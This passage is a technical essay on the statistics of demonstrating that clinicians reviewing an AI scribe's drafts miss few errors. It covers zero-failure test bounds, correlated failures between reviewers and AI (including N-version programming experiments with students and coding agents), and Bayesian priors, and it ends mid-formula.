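A system used once a day would thus take 1.32 years to test, or about four years for a zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli warn against taking much comfort from this, because the designer of a flight computer cannot choose to give it one input a day. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, so *R* grows as *K* shrinks. And testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Faster testing does not help growth models enough. With one input a minute and tests running 1,000 times faster than real use, finding the last bug in the six programs would still take 19 to 66 years.

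Human review fits the exception well in one respect. Each clinician encounters one of the scribe's errors only about once a week, but a tester can present seeded errors one after another, which cuts the time for 299 trials from almost four months to 22 hours.

The software half of the system can go much faster. If the scribe drafts a note from a stored recording in ten seconds, a hundred machines could draft 3 million notes in three and a half days. That would be enough to show an AI error rate of one in a million if all the notes were sound. But someone would still have to compare the notes with the recordings, which would take 225,000 hours at 4.5 minutes each. This is Butler and Finelli's point about checking answers.

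One way to avoid so much testing is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an undesired behaviour, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and uses it to forecast the risk at a much larger number of queries. Like a reliability growth model, the method depends on the curve still holding where there are no data. It also forecasts only the effect of increasing the number of queries, and assumes that the test queries resemble those in service.

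### The reviewer cannot be replayed

Clinicians take about 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is 2,700 times as long as the tenth of a second in Butler and Finelli's table. Reviewing 3 million seeded errors would take 83 hours at a tenth of a second each. The next table uses 4.5 minutes instead. Its last column shows how long the test would take if the hospital seeded an error in one of every 100 drafts in its normal workload of 100,000 a year, to keep errors about as rare as they are in practice.

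| Claimed bound on *m* | Errors needed, none missed | Reviewing time, back to back | Wait at one seed per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 22 hours | under 4 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 225 hours | 3 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,250 hours | 30 years |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 225,000 hours | 3,000 years |

A vendor that updates its scribe every three months would release 12 versions during the three-year test. The smallest *m* the hospital can practically claim is therefore somewhere near 0.1%, far higher than an aircraft engineer would call reliable.

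Faster reading does not solve the problem, because a reviewer who works at a different speed may miss a different share of errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system. Testers can run more tasks in a given time, put errors or hostile material into the inputs, or make the surroundings harsher, for example by causing tools to fail. In a test of human review, the counterparts are longer sessions, seeded errors and a crowded queue at night. But Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated tests for learning how a system degrades and whether it detects and recovers from faults, which is different from measuring how often it fails in ordinary use. If clinicians behaved differently under the accelerated conditions, their miss rate in the test would differ from their rate in ordinary use.

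Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for changes in performance during a session in six earlier experiments in which doctors read sets of images with many abnormal cases. In the experiments that recorded reading times, the time per case fell by 9% to 23% during the session. The share of abnormal cases that readers caught fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans, but rose by 15 points over a short session of 27 mammograms. The miss rate in a concentrated test can therefore depend on the length of the session, and it can rise or fall as the session goes on.

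Ordinary practice may be different. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, though their time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55 and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

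This is reassuring about fatigue in breast screening but less so about accelerated tests, because the decline seen in the experiments did not appear in the clinic. The hospital could learn whether its own accelerated test predicts performance in ordinary work only by comparing the result with the miss rate there. To measure a miss rate as low as 0.1%, it would have to run the slow test it was trying to avoid.

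People also learn from a test. A program can be run on the same input a million times without changing, but a clinician who has found a missing allergy in the morning may look for one all afternoon. Reviewing a few thousand seeded errors would train the clinicians, so the hospital would be measuring people with far more practice than their colleagues.

### Where the claims are modest

The argument concerns extremely low failure rates, and claims about review rarely involve rates that low. The hospital's safety case allows 10 unnoticed errors a year, or about one every 900 hours across the group. On Butler and Finelli's scale this is low reliability, with a failure rate about ten thousand times the rate at which ultrareliability begins. Zhao's example of a reasonable claim for an AI customer service is also modest, allowing up to a 2.5% chance of a serious failure in a conversation.

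Engineers have demonstrated rates well below 1%. According to Littlewood, they tested the Sizewell B protection software on about 46,000 demands after it was licensed, enough to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. The earlier evidence, which included intensive but unrepresentative testing, had persuaded assessors only of 10⁻³, not the 10⁻⁴ originally required. The newer method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes weaker assumptions about the assessor's beliefs but still requires between 46,861 and 51,882 failure-free demands for a bound of 10⁻⁴.

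The impossibility argument does not justify skipping tests of a claimed 1% miss rate. It becomes relevant when a safety case requires a lower rate. If the hospital wanted joint failures no more often than once in a million drafts, with the scribe still wrong 1% of the time, *m* would have to be at most 0.01%, which would take 30 years to demonstrate, as the table above shows.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, goes further and argues that testing can establish quite low failure rates for some software. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support, at 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most one in a million. Ashmore's automated equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a single core could run them all in about four hours. A program with few enough possible inputs can be tested on all of them.

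Ashmore also explains why the assumed failure rate matters, using the example of a system that fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component does. The backup fails with probability 10⁻² and the third component with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers who assume an implausibly low failure rate for the program will conclude that the third component needs improvement. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as the third component. Similarly, a hospital that assumes its clinicians have an *m* of one in a million will spend its safety budget on something other than the scribe and its review.

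Ashmore's result mostly doesn't apply to human review, because the testing needs an oracle (an automatic way to check whether each output is correct) and ignores interactions between software and people. Ashmore concedes that software running in real time would need 4.6 million hours of testing. Seeded errors provide the oracle, but each trial still takes a clinician several minutes.

### Records from large fleets

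Another reply, from Daniels and Tudor, is that the record proves very reliable software exists. In the nearly 30 years before they wrote, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software written to the aviation standard DO-178B, or its successor, failed to meet its requirements. There were 27,012 commercial jets in service at the time.

The record is impressive, but it took decades to accumulate. Littlewood distinguishes achieving high reliability from demonstrating it before a system enters service, and the argument about testing applies only to demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet calculation implies about 3,300 flying hours a year for each aircraft. If all 27,012 jets had flown that much for 30 years, they would have logged about 2.7 billion hours, which is an overestimate because the fleet used to be smaller. By the rule of three, even that many hours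 without a failure would support an upper limit of only about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the level often required of a single system before its first passenger flight.

The record also leaves out accidents such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Daniels and Tudor do not count these as software failures because the software met its requirements, even though the requirements were unsafe. A hospital could produce a similarly clean record for its scribe by counting only certain kinds of error.

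Human review also has large records, and they show much higher failure rates. In the English screening data, which cover a million women, two expert readers checked each woman's mammogram in a programme that monitors its results. The readers found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046, or 19% of the total, were found through symptoms within three years. If only a quarter of those later cancers were clearly visible on the earlier mammogram, in line with the retrospective studies of interval cancers, the miss rate would still be about 5.5%.

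Hospitals that use the same scribe could pool their records. A hundred groups of this size would produce 100,000 wrong drafts a year, and if reviewers missed none of them, the upper limit on the groups' average miss rate would be 0.003%. Confirming that there were no misses would take 750,000 hours of comparing ten million drafts with the recordings. Each group would still have only 1,000 errors of its own, enough to support a limit of 0.3% on its own miss rate.

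## Why two separately measured rates do not give the rate for the pair

A direct test of *m* is slow. Multiplying two separately measured rates takes fewer drafts, but it does not give the rate for the pair. The hospital group could audit a sample of drafts to estimate the scribe's error rate, *p*, and test its clinicians on planted errors to measure their baseline miss rate, *u*. Auditing 5,000 drafts would estimate a *p* of 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points, and 299 planted errors without a miss would support a limit of 1% on *u*. The product is 1 in 10,000, the joint failure rate in the safety case, and reaching it would take about 5,300 drafts instead of the 29,956 that a direct test takes. The difference is larger for stricter claims. Showing two rates of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials each without a failure, while showing a joint failure rate of one in a million directly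 takes 3 million.

### The case for multiplying

Radpour uses this shortcut to get a 6% joint failure rate. The figure is part of a reply to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% on spotting hazards. Radpour objects that a model working beside a researcher only has to catch some of what the researcher misses. The first four columns below are Radpour's. The last column gives the highest joint failure rate that the same two accuracies allow.

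| Scenario | Person spots | AI spots | Joint failure by multiplying | Highest possible joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 8% | 20% |
| Rested person, average AI | 80% | 70% | 6% | 20% |
| Tired person on a night shift | 50% | 70% | 15% | 30% |

If the AI misses every hazard that the rested person misses, it adds nothing and joint failure is 20%. If the two never miss the same hazard, joint failure is zero. The measured accuracies are compatible with any rate from zero to 20%.

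The argument for a value well below the maximum is reasonable. A model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't grow used to a danger after months of working beside it, so many of its lapses should fall in different places from a person's. Radpour also cites a study of doctors in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence than the table, because it measures people and AI working together. It is also a smaller gain than the table would suggest. Errors fell by 45%, whereas an AI that caught 70% of errors independently, and whose warnings doctors always heeded, would have cut them by 70%. (The AI in that study may have been less accurate, so this comparison is only rough.)

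Besides warning about uncritical deference, Radpour says that the gain depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts, and asks for benchmarks that measure the correlation between errors. These caveats matter more at the hospital, because a clinician starts from the scribe's draft, while Radpour's researcher and AI look for hazards in parallel.

### The missing term

A simple formula gives the error from multiplying the two rates. It comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written versions generally don't fail independently, contrary to what the method's advocates had hoped.

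Imagine all the programmers who might write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose version fails on input *x*. Easy inputs have a θ near zero and awkward ones have a higher θ. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the program will meet gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

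The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so the two versions fail together more often than the product predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others. This is true even if the programmers have never met. Eckhardt and Lee stress that picking the programmers independently does not make their programs' failures independent.

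A scribe and a clinician won't find exactly the same cases hard, so they need separate functions. Ghanem gives this version for a builder and a checker. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the scribe gets consultation *x* wrong, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the clinician misses an error in that draft. The average of *p*(*x*) is *p*. The average of *m*(*x*) over all consultations is the miss rate for errors planted in randomly chosen drafts, which is one way to measure *u*. Suppose for now that the scribe's own errors are no harder to spot than planted ones in the same draft. Joint failure is then the average of *p*(*x*) × *m*(*x*), and

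joint failure = *p* × *u* + Cov(*p*(*x*), *m*(*x*)).

The covariance, Cov, is the average of (*p*(*x*) − *p*) × (*m*(*x*) − *u*). Multiplying out the brackets gives the average of *p*(*x*) × *m*(*x*) minus *p* × *u*, which proves the formula. The covariance is positive if the cases that trip up the scribe also tend to trip up the clinician. Dividing both sides by *p* × *u* gives the dependence ratio:

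ρ = 1 + Cov / (*p* × *u*).

### Two kinds of consultation

Suppose that 80,000 of the hospital's 100,000 consultations are routine and 20,000 are complicated, and that both the scribe and the clinicians do worse on the complicated ones.

| | Routine | Complicated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Scribe's error rate | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
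| Clinicians' miss rate | 0.5% | 3% | 1% for errors planted at random |
| Unnoticed errors | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The hospital correctly measures *p* and *u* as 1% each. Their product gives an expected 10 unnoticed errors a year, but 20 occur, so *m* is 2% and ρ is 2. In the formula, routine consultations contribute 0.8 × (0.5%)² to the covariance and complicated ones contribute 0.2 × (2%)². These add up to 1 in 10,000, which equals the product of *p* and *u*.

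The hospital could multiply the two rates within each kind of consultation and add the results, which gives the right answer here. This works only if difficulty doesn't vary further within each kind. Suppose a relative does most of the talking in half of the complicated consultations, and the scribe's error rate and the clinicians' miss rate are both 5% in that half and 1% in the other. Both rates still average 3% across complicated consultations. Clinicians now miss 25 of the 500 errors in the harder half and one of the 100 in the easier half, which brings the hospital's total to 28. The hospital could not tell from the averages that it had split its cases too coarsely.

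In the extreme case, 1% of the recordings are so muffled that the scribe always gets the note wrong and the clinician always misses the error, and neither makes a mistake on the rest. Both measured rates are again 1%, but all 1,000 errors get through.

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed this for programs in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where the versions can come from different development methods and what is hard for one may be easy for another. If the clinicians missed 1.2% of errors in routine notes and only 0.2% in complicated ones, perhaps because they concentrate harder on difficult patients, *u* would still be 1%, but only 6 errors a year would get through. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely for programs. It seems more plausible for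 a person and an AI, but a hospital has to measure it before claiming a lower miss rate because of it.

Dependence can come from reading the draft as well as from case difficulty. A clinician who would have remembered the right dose unprompted may accept a wrong one after reading it in a fluent draft. The scribe's own errors may then be harder to spot than errors planted in the same notes, which would raise ρ further. Ghanem argues that reading the machine's answer before forming a view destroys a reviewer's independence, and predicts a higher ρ for reviewers who see the answer first. This is a hypothesis, which Ghanem says would be refuted if the order made no measurable difference. The remedy is to have the clinician record a judgement before seeing the draft, but this would use up much of the time that the scribe saves.

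### Independence that no test can confirm

Butler and Finelli explain why an experiment cannot show that the covariance is negligible when a system is very reliable. They consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote, each failing once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100, so assuming independence can lower the estimate by a factor of a million.

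Suppose that each of three versions fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, and that two of them fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a year's test would produce 0.09 coincident failures on average and would have about a 92% chance of producing none. A tester who takes a year without coincident failures as proof of independence will multiply the individual rates. This gives each of the three pairs a joint rate of 10⁻⁸, so the claimed rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. The true rate is more than 300 times higher. By the rule of three, a year without coincident failures supports an upper limit of only about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ an hour on the joint rate, which is higher than the failure rate of a single version.

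Longer testing does not solve the problem if the versions are also more reliable. With individual rates of 10⁻⁵ and a coincident rate of 10⁻⁷, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would still have a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. Even if the versions in the one-year example were truly independent, they would take about 3,800 years to produce their first coincident failure, so the tester could not check that coincidences are as rare as the product of the individual rates predicts.

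An experiment can refute independence if coincident failures occur more often than independence predicts. It can also support independence for systems that fail often enough to give useful data. Carrying that result over to much lower rates is extrapolation, and Butler and Finelli conclude that for ultrareliable software "negative results are possible, but never positive results". They also reject a general formula that would predict the dependence from quantities that are easier to measure. Programming mistakes arise in people's minds, so researchers could not derive such a formula from physical laws. They would have to fit it to experiments, which yield data only at high failure rates.

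The hospital's rates are far higher, but it can make the same mistake. Suppose the vendor improves the scribe until *p* is 0.1%, and clinicians miss 0.1% of planted errors but 1% of the scribe's own errors. Of the year's 100,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and clinicians have a 37% chance of catching them all. If the hospital takes a year without a miss as confirmation that the scribe's and clinicians' failures are independent, it will claim one joint failure in a million drafts, when the true rate is one in 100,000.

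### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

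Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming*, on Shape of Code, calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

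About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the vertex is at one end. The shared faults they had analysed by then all involved students from both universities, so the distance between the students had not prevented these faults.

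Supporters of N-version programming blamed the students' methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics had not tested for independence, and that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had also rejected independence. They also reported that programs could fail on the same inputs because of different faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account.

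*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case screen, and 27 of those had no failures in a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

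Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. These circles differ when the points form a long, flat triangle. Changing the programming language didn't remove the mistake. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

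Voting still helped in both experiments, but far less than multiplying the failure rates would predict. The third column of the table below is calculated from the measured failure rates, assuming independence.

| | Average failures per million, one program | Expected for three voting programs if independent | Observed for three voting programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | about 700 | about 1 | about 40 |
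| Coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 0.3 | 131 |

For the coding agents, a safety case that multiplied the separate rates would have understated the failure rate of an average trio by a factor of about 400. A second opinion can therefore be useful even if it reduces failures far less than calculated.

### From programs to reviewers

The two experiments are a reason not to presume that people or AI systems working separately on the same problem fail independently, even if they have different employers, tools or training. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, concludes that assumptions of independence are untenable, so assessors need to find the actual dependence, which is hard to do.

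The experiments do not give a value of ρ for the hospital. The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts, and the agents' programs 3.7 times as often, but both figures come from a single geometry problem. Even for that problem, the ratio depends on which programs the researchers count, and it was 155 among the agents' Pascal programs alone. The programmers also had to solve the problem from scratch, whereas a clinician has to notice that somebody else's answer is wrong, which could be easier or harder.

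Ghanem expects a person and a model to share fewer blind spots than two models do, because they learn in different ways from different material. Ghanem cites research on images altered to fool AI classifiers, which measurably affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then far less than they affect the classifiers. But the panels studied by Shi and colleagues did much worse on the questions that an AI model had got wrong, so people and models can find the same questions hard.

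In medicine, one study measured the combination directly by having 50 professionals read the same 180 mammograms with and without a computer's help. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed it in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They wanted a better method because computer aids can make some decisions worse, and common ways of assessing the aids may not reveal this. Separate accuracy figures for the reader alone and the computer alone could not have revealed it either.

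### How uncertain a measured ρ is

The hospital could try to correct the product of the two rates by measuring ρ and multiplying by that too. Suppose its clinicians miss five of 300 replayed errors (1.67%) and three of 300 planted ones (1%). The ratio of these miss rates, ρ, is about 1.7.

Chance alone could easily have produced this difference. If both kinds of error were equally hard to spot, each of the eight misses would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other, and a five-to-three split would not be unusual. More generally, if the groups are the same size and misses are rare, each miss falls among the replayed errors with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). Five of the eight misses did, which gives a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 24% to 91% for that probability, and so a ρ between about 0.3 and 11. The scribe's errors could be missed from about a third as often as the planted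 ones to about eleven times as often.

Estimating *m* through ρ also wastes information. If the replayed errors are representative, they measure *m* directly, and five misses in 300 give an upper limit of about 3.5% at 95% confidence. Multiplying the hospital's upper limit on *u*, 2.6%, by a ρ of 11 would instead give 28%. The ratio would be useful if it stayed the same when the scribe changed, because the hospital could then measure it once and afterwards test only *u*. But Ghanem expects model updates to change ρ.

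To estimate ρ with a 95% interval that extends no further than a factor of two either side, the hospital needs about 16 misses in each group. If clinicians miss 1% of both kinds of error, that takes 1,600 replayed errors and 1,600 planted ones, or 240 hours of reviewing at 4.5 minutes each. If they miss 10%, about 140 of each are enough, and if they miss 0.1%, it takes 16,000 of each and 2,400 hours. Showing that clinicians' misses are independent of the AI's errors therefore takes more reviewing when they miss fewer errors. If they catch all 299 errors of each kind, the hospital can put an upper limit of 1% on *m* and on *u*, but ρ remains unknown because every positive value is compatible with no misses.

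The value of ρ also depends on where the tester plants the errors used to measure *u*. In the example with 80,000 routine consultations, planting errors in randomly chosen drafts gives a *u* of 1% and a ρ of 2. Planting 40% of them in routine notes and 60% in complicated ones, the same proportions as the scribe's own errors, gives a *u* of 2% and a ρ of 1. Both pairs of values correctly show that 20 errors a year get through. But combining the *u* of 1% from the first test with the ρ of 1 from the second wrongly gives 10.

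## What prior belief can add, and what it cannot

The hospital's clinicians have years of practice, and it seems wasteful to ignore that experience when testing them. A prior is a probability distribution describing what an assessor believes about a rate before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results, so a favourable prior can replace many of the 299 clean trials. The safety case then rests partly on the prior, so somebody has to justify that prior.

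### Belief counted in trials

Assessors usually express prior belief about a miss rate *m* as a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Beta(α, β) weights each value of *m* in proportion to *m*^(α−1) × (1 − *m*)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β).

A beta prior, Beta(α, β), gives a weight to each possible miss rate *m*. A reviewer with miss rate *m* catches an error with probability 1 − *m*, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each *m* by 1 − *m* for every catch and by *m* for every miss. Each catch therefore adds 1 to β, and each miss adds 1 to α. After *n* catches and no misses, the distribution is Beta(α, β + *n*).

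The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every miss rate as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that *m* exceeds *b* is (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹, and setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% limit of about 3/*n*, as the rule of three does. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for an assessor who claims no knowledge, puts extra weight near 0 and near 1. Clean trials quickly rule out the values near 1 but not those near 0, so the limit is lower, about 1.9/*n*.

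An informative prior represents a definite belief about the miss rate. Beta(1, 99), for example, has a mean of 1% and is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 98 trials without a miss. After 100 real trials without a miss, it becomes Beta(1, 199), and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1.5%. Without the informative prior, the same 100 trials give a limit of 3%, so about half of the evidence for the 1.5% limit comes from the prior belief.

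| Prior | 95% limit before any trial | After 100 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 2.9% | 298 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99.4% | 1.9% | 191 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 1.5% | 200 |
| Beta(1, 299) | 1.0% | 0.75% | 0 |

An assessor who starts from the last row can accept the hospital's claim before any clinician has reviewed a wrong draft. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so it gives the assessor no basis for choosing which row to start from.

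### Priors that are supposed to be neutral

Many analysts avoid this choice by using a prior meant to carry no information. Winkler and colleagues show that this approach breaks down when the test contains no failures, because different priors of this kind give different limits. In their contrast-agent example, the uniform prior gives a limit of 1.8%, as the rule of three does. Other Beta(α, α) priors give lower limits as α shrinks, approaching zero. After only 10 trials without a failure, the limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective, and that assessors should state what they really know.

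Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, defend the uniform prior. They find that, among the common neutral priors, only the uniform and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. This agreement matters in a safety case because a hospital that used the Jeffreys prior could claim a miss rate of at most 1% after 191 trials without a miss, yet clinicians who miss exactly 1% of errors would achieve that result about 15% of the time. The zero-failure bound keeps that chance below 5%.

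Tuyl and colleagues also correct a popular extension of the rule, which says that after *n* cases without an event, three is a reasonable upper limit on the number in the next *n*. The 3 is a limit on the average number, and the actual number varies around that average. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one miss in the next *n* cases after a clean run of *n* is about one in two, and it halves with each additional miss. The chance of at most three misses is therefore about 93.75%, so a 95% limit has to allow four. After 299 clean trials, the hospital should not be surprised by four misses in the next 299 errors.

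### A weak prior with a strong effect

Winkler and colleagues recommend asking an expert for the average of the prior and one or two other points on it, and fitting a beta distribution to the answers. For the contrast agent, they use the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, as the average and suppose a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The fitted prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% given by the rule of three.

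They describe this prior as equivalent to having seen 28 patients, compared with the 167 real ones, but its shape gives it a large effect. Because its α is only 0.042, it puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. The expert never expressed that belief, which came from fitting a beta distribution to two numbers. Clean trials cannot reveal the problem, because they are what such a low risk would produce.

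A prior does less harm when the data outweigh it. In the newborn screening case, Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose Beta(1, 999) for the false-positive rate. The programme had already recorded about 13,000 correct negatives, so the prior supplied about a fourteenth of the combined evidence. The hospital wants a prior because it has few real trials, but a prior influences the result most when trials are few.

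### Where a prior for *m* could come from

Evidence about other reviewers is the easiest to find, and most of it is unfavourable. The physicians tested by Biro and colleagues, for example, missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. If the hospital gives that result the weight of only three reviews, two of them misses, its prior is Beta(2, 1). After 299 clean trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is then 1.6% instead of 1%. An informative prior can therefore weaken the hospital's claim, and a hospital that uses one only when it helps is leaving out evidence.

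Clinicians elsewhere who use the same scribe would be a better source of prior belief. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that when a new product is judged by earlier, similar ones, the sample may not represent the earlier products, and the new one may not belong with them. They found no measure of software similarity that could settle whether, for example, an automatic landing system resembles a computer that flies the whole aircraft. Nobody has such a measure for two groups of clinicians with different patients and workloads. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that a good record for the development method, combined with a clean test of the product, gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

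The hospital could also use its own clinicians' results on another task, such as checking discharge letters for mistakes. Those results would be some evidence of how carefully the clinicians read, but weaker evidence of whether they notice what a scribe leaves out, because that depends on the errors as well as on the reader.

The most tempting source for a prior is the same reviewers' record on errors that the AI did not make, because the hospital can collect plenty of those. Suppose its clinicians have caught 299 out of 299 mistakes by junior doctors. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for the baseline miss rate *u* is Beta(1, 300), with a 95% upper limit of about 1%. If the assessor adopts this as the prior for *m*, the safety case needs no trials with AI errors.

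That step assumes that *m* equals *u*, meaning that the dependence ratio ρ is 1. This is the same independence assumption that makes it unsafe to multiply separately measured rates, and calling it a prior does not provide evidence for it. An assessor who considers ratios of 1, 5 and 20 equally likely would have to lower the probability that *m* is at most 1% from 95% to about 51%.

### Discounting borrowed data

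An assessor who thinks that borrowed data are only partly relevant can give them less weight. The simplest way is to count each borrowed trial as a fraction δ of a real one, which statisticians call a power prior. Suppose the clinicians have caught all 1,000 of the junior doctors' errors, and the assessor sets δ at 0.1. The borrowed data then count as 100 clean trials. If the clinicians also catch all 100 of the scribe's errors, the limit on *m* is 1.5%, half of what the 100 direct trials support alone. With a δ of 0.3, the assessor could claim 1% without any direct trials. The claim therefore depends on the value of δ, and the junior doctors' errors contain no information about what that value should be.

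Discounting weakens the borrowed evidence but doesn't correct it if it is misleading. If the clinicians really miss 2% of the scribe's errors, they have a 13% chance of catching 100 in a row. The hospital would then report a limit of 1.5%, which is below the true rate. Without the borrowed data, it would have reported 3%, which is above the true rate.

A cap on the weight of the prior has a similar weakness. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark from only a few results. It sets the average of a beta prior from public evaluations and fixes the prior's weight at two observations. This is a sensible precaution for a success rate near the middle of the range, because a few real results soon outweigh the prior, but it is not cautious for a rare miss. A prior with an average of 1% and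 a weight of two observations is Beta(0.02, 1.98), which has a 95% limit of about 3% before any trial and about 0.4% after ten trials without a miss. The limits are this low because the probability piles up near zero, as it did for the contrast agent.

The assessor could instead put a probability on the borrowed data being relevant. Suppose the assessor gives even odds that the 1,000 junior doctors' errors are a fair guide to the scribe's, and the clinicians then catch all 100 of the scribe's errors. The probability that *m* exceeds 1% depends on what the assessor expects if the borrowed data are *not* a fair guide. It is 0.4% if the assessor would consider every miss rate equally likely in that case, and 13% if the assessor would expect *m* to be 2%. The results differ because 100 catches without a miss nearly rule out most of the miss rates in the first case, but are still plausible at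 a miss rate of 2%.

### Putting the doubt where it hurts most

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the few beliefs that an assessor can justify, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the worst result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) to examine a kind of reasoning they had met in safety cases. An engineer who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 may treat it as certain that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor involved a similar retreat from a strong claim to a weaker one.

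Experts find it hard to describe a whole distribution, so Bishop and colleagues ask for one point on it. The expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*, and says nothing more. The worst prior that fits puts all of the confidence at *y* itself and all of the doubt at 1, where every case fails. The chance of failure on the next case is then

*y* × (1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

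For the hospital, 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 1% gives 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005, or about 6%. In a year with 1,000 wrong drafts, that is about 60 expected misses, compared with the 10 in the safety case. Most of them come from the 5% doubt, which is easy to overlook in the claim "1% at 95% confidence".

However strong a claim is, the chance of failure it supports can never be smaller than the doubt about the claim. The engineer's 99% confidence in a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure therefore supports only about 1 in 100, ten times worse than the supposedly cautious figure. Supporting 1 in 1,000 from a belief in 1 in 10,000 would take 99.91% confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too harsh to be useful without test results.

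Clean trials help because they rule out the worst possibilities. Reviewers who miss everything can't catch even one error, so the doubt can no longer sit at 1. Suppose that it sits at some other rate *z*, above *y*. After *n* clean trials, the chance of a miss on the next case is

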